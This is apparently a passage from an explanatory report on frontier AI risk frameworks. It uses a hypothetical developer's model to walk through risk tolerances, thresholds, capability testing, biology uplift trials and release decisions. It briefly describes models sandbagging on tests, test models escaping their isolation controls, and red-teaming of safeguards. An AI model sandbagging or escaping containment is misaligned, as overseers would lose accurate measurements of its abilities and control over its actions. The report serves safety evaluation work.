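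Larkspur's tolerance is one in ten thousand per year. Campos and colleagues think regulators should choose such numbers through a democratic process, as is normal in other dangerous industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. No regulator has set a comparable number for AI, so developers choose their own, and outside reviewers have found what they state to be weak.

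With a tolerance in hand, Larkspur can work out what its safeguards have to do. If *N* is the number of attempts per year, *a* the chance of success that the model adds to each attempt, *s* the share of attempts in which the safeguards stop the gang from getting the model's help, and *T* the tolerance, then

*N* × *a* × (1 − *s*) must be no more than *T*.

Larkspur guesses that gangs will make ten attempts a year, and in the threat model, the AI model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Without safeguards, the AI model would have about a 1% chance per year of causing a successful attack, which is a hundred times the tolerance. The safeguards must therefore stop 99% of attempts. If the AI model instead raised each attempt's chance of success by 1 percentage point, the risk without safeguards would be a thousand times the tolerance, and the safeguards would have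 to stop 99.9%.

The risk indicator is used to estimate the added chance. Suppose that experts judge that a model which completes ten practice break-ins adds 0.01% per attempt, one that completes twenty adds 0.1%, and one that completes thirty adds 1%. To stay within the same tolerance, the developer needs safeguards that stop 90% of attempts in the first case, 99% in the second and 99.9% in the third. Campos and colleagues explain that fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determines the third. They add that few safeguards are available against the worst harms, so in practice a developer often has to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's abilities. They say that a developer that can't reach the required level of safeguards must put development on hold.

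This exposes two faults in Larkspur's original rule. The rule requires filters that stop 99% of requests once a model can complete twenty break-ins, but L3 completed twenty-six when it had ten attempts at each, and 99% is not enough at that level. A single threshold suits only models that score close to it. The rule is also based on requests, while the calculation is based on attempts. If a gang can reword a blocked request and try again, and each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the gang has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about seventy tries. Larkspur needs to measure whether its safeguards stop an attacker who keeps trying, for example by closing the account after a few blocked requests.

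### How much each guess matters

The table shows what happens when Larkspur changes its guesses.

| Change | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 100 attempts per year instead of 10 | 99.9% |
| Added chance of 1% instead of 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Tolerance of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 attempt per year | 90% |
| Added chance of 0.01% | 90% |
| Tolerance of 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
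| Attempts and added chance both ten times higher | 99.99% |
| Attempts and added chance both ten times lower | 0% |

A tenfold error in any one guess changes the permitted failure rate tenfold. The last two rows are the most worrying. If Larkspur has overestimated both the number of attempts and the added chance tenfold, it doesn't need safeguards. If it has underestimated both tenfold, its safeguards must fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

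The tolerance matters just as much, although it is a choice and not an estimate. Campos and colleagues' example of a 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure is a thousand times looser than Larkspur's, and under it Larkspur could release L3 without filters. (Their figure covers every kind of attacker and infrastructure, so a fair share for one scenario would be smaller.)

The calculation also assumes that the safeguards stop skilled and unskilled gangs equally often. If the gangs that get past the safeguards are also the ones best able to use the model's help, 99% is too low even if every guess is right.

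### Asking experts for the numbers

With so little data on past failures, Larkspur has to get the added chance from expert judgement. SaferAI's researchers have done the most detailed published work on collecting such judgements. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed at one step of an attack on a large American company, creating and deploying malware. The pilot used five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of forty hacking exercises. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes to solve the easiest of the five and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its AI model could solve. They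 then discussed and revised their estimates.

The researchers gave the experts a starting figure of 25% for a group without AI. On average, the experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks, but they disagreed widely. The exercise was also small and hurried. The experts had fifteen minutes per task, eleven of the twenty people invited agreed to take part, and only seven answered every question.

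The later and much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), built risk models for nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to state espionage, and estimated the yearly damage from each in dollars. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They worked only on ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, a scenario that alone required fifty estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

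In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. The two decreases may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts sometimes gave much narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the average.

The human experts differed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, and these differences grew as the AI model became more capable. They differed less about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI figure they had been shown. Experts might be expected to give wider ranges when their estimates are far from the group's average, but the correlation between the two ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some hardly did this.

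On average, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human group estimated a far larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. In Larkspur's calculation, a factor of ten is the difference between 99% and 99.9%, so the company's choice of experts could determine whether L3 is fit for release. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

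The estimates are also dated. The study's "state of the art" case reflects October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks. Its other case, a model that solves even the hardest tasks, is probably closer to today's frontier, given OpenAI's warning about Astra in August 2026.

Some checks are possible without waiting for an attack. While developing the method, SaferAI's researchers gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging for the no-AI figures, but it was only one reviewer, and the figures for attackers who have AI matter most to Larkspur.

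The harder problem is that nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against outcomes unless the catastrophe happens. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, list this among the field's unsolved problems. They suggest building several risk models on different assumptions and looking for conclusions that hold across them. For example, two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of ten, but both might predict that filters reduce it more than identity checks do.

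They also warn that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound, because analysts model only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound is good enough for deciding which safeguard to build first, but a developer needs the upper end of the range to show that risk is within a tolerance. If Larkspur's experts put the added chance between 0.01% and 1%, the company should plan for 1% and safeguards that stop 99.9%, and treat the lower figures as a reason to collect more evidence.

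### Three ways to set a threshold

Larkspur's twenty break-ins are a capability threshold, which depends only on what the model can do. A developer can test for it before release without guessing how many criminals will try, and an outside evaluator can repeat the test. But risk depends on more than capability. The same L3 is far more dangerous if Larkspur publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards, yet it completes the same number of break-ins. A capability threshold alone also doesn't show whether the safeguards attached to it are good enough.

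Larkspur could instead set the threshold at an estimated risk of one in ten thousand per year. Such a threshold takes account of the safeguards and the form of release, and allows comparison with other dangers. The estimates behind it are also easier to prove wrong. A prediction of "significant" harm is consistent with almost any outcome, but a developer that predicts AI will make cybercrime ten times as costly needs to revise its risk model if losses stay level. The weakness is the quality of the estimates. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) had to choose a figure for current worldwide losses from cybercrime before they could estimate what AI adds. They used $500 billion per year, from an estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They regard the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a minimum.

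A third kind of threshold is based only on the risk that a model adds beyond what other available models already allow. If criminals can get equally good help from a rival's product, Larkspur protects few people by holding L3 back and loses customers to a company that may be less careful. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that fixed standards could put a developer at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

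However, each release changes the baseline for the next. If the industry lets each new model add up to a tenth to the existing risk, the risk after twenty-five releases could be almost eleven times what it was at the start. The Forum calls this "risk creep". Standards for safeguards can fall in the same way. If Larkspur's rival has filters that stop 90% of attempts, Larkspur can cite them to justify the same rate for itself, and the rival can then cite Larkspur.

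A developer can avoid the creep by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the risk before language models existed. That baseline is becoming harder to measure, and Jackson and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as criminals build AI into their ordinary work and fewer attacks happen without it. Researchers may have to run experiments in which some volunteers have AI and others don't.

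For now, the most defensible approach is to use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and leave the release decision to a separate process, as Anterola and colleagues do. Their method produces usable but very uncertain figures for cyberattacks, while for biological weapons they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical estimate. Comparisons with other companies' models can give a developer reason to warn governments about a rival's product, but they shouldn't lead the developer to accept more risk.

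### Could two readers apply the same threshold alike?

Published thresholds mostly describe capabilities, and their wording is open to interpretation. Anterola and colleagues compare three companies' cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's High level applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance "by automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Google's September 2025 version referred to "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". In an earlier policy, Anthropic described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but said that the exact threshold was not yet clear. Anthropic dropped the category in version 3 without specifying that threshold.

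Two assessors at Larkspur could apply OpenAI's thresholds to L3 and reach different results. L3 breaks into twenty-six of forty practice networks, which have up-to-date software but no security staff watching them. The first assessor considers these networks "reasonably hardened" and puts L3 at OpenAI's High level. The second thinks any serious real-world target would have staff on watch, and puts L3 below High. Both readings fit OpenAI's wording. To resolve the disagreement, OpenAI would have to specify the defences, the number of attempts and the success rate.

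Google's wording is harder to apply, because the assessors would also need to estimate how many attackers would use L3 and how much damage they would do. One assessor might take "severe" to mean a billion dollars in damage and the other a thousand deaths. Anterola and colleagues classify Google's threshold as outcome-based and OpenAI's as capability-based, and point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold. A regulator comparing the two companies' reports might then wrongly conclude that one model was safer than the other.

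Both assessors would agree on whether L3 had completed twenty break-ins with ten attempts at each. Precise wording makes agreement much more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In SaferAI's pilot, researchers asked a small group of specialists one carefully written question and still had to discard the answers of two who had misunderstood it.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

If every developer used the same thresholds, a company could no longer point to a rival's weaker ones. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, which any company could exceed, and a common way of measuring it. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, makes a more ambitious proposal. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could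 loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The company argues that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

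The proposal resembles a paired threshold, with perplexity as the risk indicator and people's ability to monitor the model as the control indicator. But OpenAI gives no perplexity score at which the first limit would apply. It also states no tolerance, leaving society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, says the proposal amounts to saying "there are no limits". Constantin notes that the post also doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

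That criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, which would stop nothing today. It is less fair to the idea, since developers have to agree that they want a common threshold before they can negotiate the number. The choice of perplexity may cause more trouble later. Perplexity measures general ability and isn't tied to any particular threat model, so a score alone can't show whether a model would help a gang shut off a city's water. Someone would still have to estimate how much harm becomes possible at each score, as SaferAI's experts tried to do for Cybench.

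## Measuring a model's capabilities before release

Larkspur's rule about filters depends on how many practice break-ins L3 can complete, which varies greatly with how the testers work. L3 completed twelve when testers allowed one attempt at each network and twenty-six when they allowed ten. Before testing starts, a framework should therefore specify what triggers an assessment, which version of the model the testers use, how hard they try to bring out its abilities, what result counts as crossing the threshold, and how much margin to leave.

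### What triggers an assessment

The most obvious trigger for an assessment is a launch. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats this for later versions only if the model is materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks. Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the last release. If Larkspur released five updates to L3, each 8% better than the one before, no single update might look important, but the fifth would be 47% better than the version the testers saw.

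A change in how people can use a model may also call for a new assessment at OpenAI, such as letting customers fine-tune an old model (train it further on their own data) or publishing its weights. OpenAI also assesses agents that only its own staff will use, if they substantially advance the frontier, and minor updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. Anthropic assesses risks mainly on a schedule, but adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any for which it has already published a risk analysis.

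Companies that train many models need a low-effort way to decide which ones to examine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a computing-power threshold below which models are not assessed, unless they are specialised in an area such as biological sequences. Some developers also track benchmark scores during training and investigate sharp departures from the usual trend, including unusually low scores, which may mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

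Most of these triggers depend on someone judging that a change is "material" or "significant", and that person usually works for the company that wants to release the model. Larkspur could limit this discretion by requiring a written reason each time it skips an assessment.

### Which version to test, and how hard to try

If Larkspur has trained L3 to refuse attack requests, L3 may complete no break-ins even if it has the skill. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks). If OpenAI planned to publish the weights, it would also fine-tune the model, as an attacker could. These tests measure how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. The developer then has to test the safeguards separately.

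The test version should otherwise be as close as possible to the version people will use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are trying to test a snapshot from late in training and then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within limits, but these techniques aren't reliable yet. If Larkspur tests a snapshot and then trains L3 to write code for three more weeks, the results may understate what customers can do with it.

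Removing safeguards also makes testing more dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in the Hugging Face break-in had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability, and that they got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation so that one compromised program can't by itself open a route to the internet. It also requires monitoring for all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A framework that requires strong elicitation should also require equally strong containment.

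How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. The Forum suggests matching what realistic attackers could achieve with their money and skills. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better techniques after a release. For automated AI research, Google may also use its own rate of progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into that than it does itself.

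Larkspur can make "enough" easier to check by recording L3's score at several levels of effort. If doubling the attempts at each network from ten to twenty raises the score only from twenty-six to twenty-seven, further attempts are hardly worth making, and the testers should try better tools instead. If the score rises to thirty-three, it is still climbing and nobody yet knows where it will stop. The framework could fix a minimum number of attempts, a set of tools and a budget, and require the testers to continue until doubling the effort adds no more than one break-in. It could also give the result an expiry date, as the Forum suggests, because new techniques may appear within months of launch.

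### What score counts, and how much margin to leave

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether it has, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model. Settling the question can take weeks after a first result. OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra was provisional until 1 September, when the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

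Some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before a test begins, which makes it harder to change the pass mark after seeing the results. The Forum warns that this can be too rigid, because testers often discover flaws in a test only when they run it. Larkspur could allow changes as long as testers record each one before they know how it would affect the result.

Chance also affects the score. Suppose a cheaper model, L3 Lite, completes fifteen of the forty break-ins, and the forty networks are a random sample of those a gang might attack. At 95% confidence, L3 Lite's true success rate could be as high as 52%, which is above the 50% that Larkspur's threshold represents. Only a score of fourteen or lower rules out 50%. The framework applies its stricter rules only at sixteen or above, so its margin is too small even if the testers brought out everything the model can do.

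The margin must also cover improvements between tests. If Larkspur expects better tools to add three break-ins over the next six months, the stricter rules should start at about twelve.

Companies seldom express their margins this precisely. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed a release under ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds, which left the distance to judgement. Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, but it may change an alert threshold after a model reaches it if the company decides that the critical level is still distant. That can be sensible, because staff will ignore an alert that every model triggers. But it also lets a developer move a threshold just after a model has crossed it, so a framework should require new evidence, preferably from a different kind of test, before any such change.

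### Benchmarks, experts and human trials

Developers have three main ways to measure dangerous abilities. In this table, the times for the first two come from the Forum. The costs come from METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run a large human trial.

| Method | Time and cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark: a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score | Days to run; about $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create two leading biology benchmarks | Tasks are isolated and often far removed from the harm |
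| Expert red-teaming: specialists try to get dangerous help from the model | A few days to a couple of weeks, as part of a test of specific skills | Experts may concentrate on the wrong obstacles |
| Human trial: people attempt a realistic task with or without the model | Months of work; $1.9 million for the large biology trial | Each trial covers few threats, and the models soon become outdated |

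Developers often start with the test that takes the fewest resources, comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they already consider safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, they may stop there. Otherwise they test for bottlenecks, the skills that experts think an attacker lacks and would need to cause severe harm. If the model has those skills, developers can add safeguards as a precaution or simulate a large part of the attack.

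The bottleneck approach works only if the experts have chosen the right skill. In Larkspur's threat model, the gang has to cross from the utility's office network into its control systems. If L3 can't help with that step, the testers may conclude that the gang couldn't carry out the attack. But the gang might use another company's model for the crossing and L3 for everything else, or L3 might find a route the experts hadn't thought of. The Forum lists both kinds of error as weaknesses of the method.

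Developers can save work by reusing a benchmark on each new model, but usually not for long. METR points out that models soon score highly on most benchmarks, after which the results no longer help rule out dangerous capabilities.

### Two human trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Of the 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

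The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

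The results are too imprecise to show that the models of 2025 didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

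If Larkspur's rule is to hold a model back when a trial finds a statistically significant benefit to attackers, the company can pass almost any model by running a trial that is too small. The rule should instead require the upper end of the confidence interval for that benefit to be below a stated limit. If the limit were a doubling of attackers' success, the models in this trial would not have passed.

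In other respects the trial was careful. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it but had no authority over the design, and the staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers did lower the pass mark for making the virus after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group.

The trial may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot these errors. A determined attacker would also have more than eight weeks to learn. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials and divided the work into separate tasks, which removed obstacles a real attacker would face.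 METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

In a second trial, by contrast, AI models helped novices substantially, and novices who used them outperformed even experts. The trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Breen, Cai, Götting et al., 2026), compared novices with and without the models on eight sets of biosecurity tasks that they could do at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

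The two results are compatible because someone can know what to do at a laboratory bench without being able to do it. Participants in both groups of the Cambridge trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle cells. A developer that relied only on the computer tasks could overestimate how close a novice was to making a virus. With only the laboratory trial, it could miss how much easier the necessary knowledge had become to get, which matters more for people who already have laboratory skills.

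The Cambridge trial took four people more than a year to organise and run, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. In its post, METR proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every release. Under this plan, a developer might sell a model for some months before learning that it needs stronger safeguards. This delay may be tolerable for a model the company can restrict or withdraw, but not for one whose weights it has published. METR also wants researchers to start piloting trials of whether models help teams of experts, which will be harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

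### What a run of failures proves

Suppose Larkspur's testers give L3 thirty attempts at crossing into a utility's control systems, and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be almost 10%. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 9.5% and *n* is 30, this chance is 5%. The testers can therefore rule out success rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

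| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers assume no successes. If L3 succeeds once, the testers need 93 attempts to rule out a 5% success rate. Repeated attempts increase the risk here too, since ten attempts at that rate give an attacker a 40% chance of at least one success.

The last row shows why Larkspur can't test its whole threat model directly. In Larkspur's calculation, a gang without AI has a 0.1% chance of shutting off the water, and L3 raises this to 0.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need roughly 20,000 gangs in each group. Developers therefore have to test the separate steps, where success is common enough to measure, and use a risk model to combine the results. Any error in the risk model carries over into the final risk estimate, however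 good the tests are.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the testers make sixty attempts, ten on each of only six networks. If attempts on the same network nearly always have the same result, the extra attempts add very little. The testers effectively have six results, and six failures rule out only the possibility that L3 can break into more than 39% of such networks.

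Even fifty-nine failures on fifty-nine networks support a conclusion only about the kind of network the testers sampled. If all of them run modern office software and the water utility uses twenty-year-old controllers, Larkspur has learned little about the utility. More attempts on the same kind of network won't help, and no formula can show how different the two kinds are. Someone who knows how utilities work has to judge the difference, and the framework should require them to put their reasons in writing.

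### When a test gives the wrong answer

A model may have seen the test questions during training, which researchers call contamination. The usual sign is a high score on published questions and a much lower one on new questions of the same kind. In a test for dangerous abilities, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but it can also hide a danger when developers compare models. If L2, an older model that Larkspur considers safe, had memorised the answers, L3 could score below it and pass, despite being far more capable. A framework can require developers to search the training data for test questions and to keep some tasks private.

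When a test is saturated, the newest models all score close to the maximum, so it can't distinguish between them. METR reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Scores like that leave the risk unclear, as Anthropic found with its own biology tests. The framework should state in advance that a saturated test can't count in a model's favour, and name the harder test that will replace it.

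Test records often show signs of weak elicitation. L3 might break into one network but fail at a nearly identical one, or stop because a tool crashed. The Forum recommends separating faults that testers could easily fix from real limits on what the model can do. A framework can require testers to read a sample of the failed attempts and sort each one this way. If eight of L3's fourteen failures came from a broken tool, its score of twenty-six is not usable.

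The hardest case is sandbagging, in which a model holds back during a test. Possible signs include a score far below what the model's general ability would predict, or a gap between its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. OpenAI's framework offers two responses, which are to find a way to elicit the ability despite the sandbagging, or to use a cautious upper estimate based on results in which the model wasn't holding back. The second response requires testers to know which results those are. If they can't tell, a framework should not count a low score as evidence of safety, and should apply the safeguards that a higher score would have triggered.

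A test with none of these faults can still measure the wrong thing. Cybersecurity assessments often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text on a practice computer. The Forum warns that such exercises reflect only limited aspects of real attacks. L3 might do well at them but fail against a utility whose staff notice the intrusion. It might also do badly at them but still write the deceptive email that gets a gang into a utility's systems. When a benchmark and a more realistic trial disagree, as in biology, that is a strong sign of this problem. To catch it sooner, Larkspur could require its staff to identify the step in the threat model that each test represents, and to ask someone who has defended a real water utility whether success at the test would make that step easier.

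## From test results to a release decision

L3 has completed twenty-six of forty practice break-ins, and Larkspur now has to decide whether to release it. Larkspur compares the result with its thresholds, tests its safeguards, judges the residual risk, writes down its argument and lets people challenge it. Then someone makes the decision and records the conditions. OpenAI organises this work around two documents. Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could happen, the protections against each type of harm, how well those protections work, the residual risk and any gaps in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports.

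### Comparing the results with the thresholds

L3 is easy to place, because twenty-six is more than twenty, but real results often need interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of the laboratory knowledge a novice would need to make a known biological weapon. (Developers publish a system card with a model to explain how they tested and protected it.) On one test of sixty questions about practical know-how, Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counts each refusal as correct, because the model may have been able to answer correctly, and this raised the score to 90%.

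A developer that counted refusals as wrong answers could make a model look less dangerous by training it to refuse. After adjusting for refusals, Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI suspects two of those three tests are saturated and treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

OpenAI decided that Astra was below High on AI self-improvement. The model solved 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which was under the indicative threshold. OpenAI also concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly held back in tests. This concession weakens the finding on self-improvement but not those on biology or cyberattacks, since holding back can't produce a high score.

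### Testing the safeguards

OpenAI asks its staff to plan separately for severe harm from people who misuse a model and from models that act on their own. To address misuse, a developer might claim that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to persuade it, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address misalignment, it might claim that the model can't do the damage alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it has no means of acting on the outside world.

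Suppose Larkspur hires attackers to make 500 attempts on L3's safeguards, and lets them reword and retry within each attempt until the system closes their account. Two attempts succeed, so the safeguards have stopped 99.6%. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.25%, so Larkspur can't yet claim the 99% that its rule requires. If no attempt had succeeded, 299 attempts would have been enough.

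Testers' knowledge of a system matters as much as how often they attack it. For Astra, OpenAI let much of its internal red team see the model's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, neither of which a real attacker would have. Four private firms had less access but could see which layer of the defences had blocked them. Testers with such advantages find weaknesses sooner, so a clean result from them is stronger evidence of safety than one from testers who used only the ordinary product.

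Developers also need to know how often the safeguards block harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would pass any refusal test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

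### Judging the residual risk

Larkspur can now put its measurements into the formula from its threat model. It expects ten attempts a year. On the most cautious expert estimate, L3 adds 1 percentage point to each attempt's chance of success, and the safeguards may let through 1.25% of attempts. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 1 in 800, more than twelve times the company's tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

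A manager who wanted to sell L3 could use the middle estimates instead. If L3 adds 0.1 percentage points and the safeguards let through the 0.4% that testers measured, the risk is one in 25,000, well within the tolerance. The model, tests and safeguards are the same in both calculations, so the framework should fix in advance which estimates the company will use.

Larkspur could also limit who gets access. If identity checks turn away nine gangs in ten, the cautious figure falls to one in 8,000, which is still slightly too high. That figure also assumes that the identity checks and the filters fail independently, but a gang that can forge a company's identity is probably better than average at fooling filters too. OpenAI tries to reduce one version of this problem by training Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers that watch for the same requests, so that they are less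 likely to share a weakness. Separate training doesn't address the risk that one gang is skilled enough to get past every safeguard.

OpenAI's Safeguards Reports must assess residual risk but need not quantify it. Its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

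### Checklists, risk reports and safety cases

Larkspur has to present all this to the person who decides, and it can do so in three kinds of document.

| | Checklist | Risk report | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Questions with yes-or-no answers | Evidence on one or more risks, with a judgement of each | One claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with the argument for it |
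| Larkspur's version | "Have testers attacked the filters?" Yes. | "The risk that L3 helps a gang shut off the water is above our tolerance" | "Selling L3 to vetted security firms keeps the risk below one in ten thousand per year, because..." |
| Best use | Catching a step that someone forgot | Tracking several models over time | Decisions where a wrong yes would be very costly |
| Typical failure | A true answer to the wrong question | A rating that readers can't trace to the evidence | A neat argument with an untested assumption inside it |

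Checklists are highly reliable, in the sense defined earlier, because two assessors will usually tick the same boxes, but their validity is poor. Larkspur's testers can truthfully answer that they attacked the filters, and the form would not show that 500 attempts were too few.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of the second kind. Anthropic published the 186-page report on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The report is organised by threat model: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic breaks down misalignment risk the most formally and rates the threats in words.

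Readers can follow why the ratings changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, reports that misalignment went from "very low" to "low". Automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of that rating because models had saturated its best task-based tests. The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic discovered that some of its biology filters had not been running. Anthropic had tied that rating to a particular safeguard, so the rating changed when the safeguard failed, whereas the discovery would not have affected a general statement that the company takes biological risk seriously. However, readers can't tell from verbal ratings whether a move from "very low" to "low" means twice the risk or ten times.

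Larkspur can lay out its own report on L3 as numbered claims, each with its evidence and its main limitation, followed by an overall judgement:

1. L3 adds at most 1 percentage point to a gang's chance of success in each attempt. The evidence is the break-in tests and the experts' estimates. The practice networks run modern software, and many utilities don't.
2. Gangs will make no more than ten attempts a year. This is a guess based on past attacks, and the number could rise if attacks become easier.
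3. The safeguards stop at least 98.75% of attempts. The evidence is the 500 test attacks. The testers had two weeks, and a gang can take months.
4. Nobody will steal the weights. The evidence is an outside security review, which did not cover Larkspur's own employees.

The overall judgement is that the risk could be as high as one in 800 per year, which is above the tolerance.

A critic can now see which claims to challenge. An error in claim 2 changes the result proportionally, but an error in claim 4 is worse because claim 3 doesn't apply to someone who has stolen the weights.

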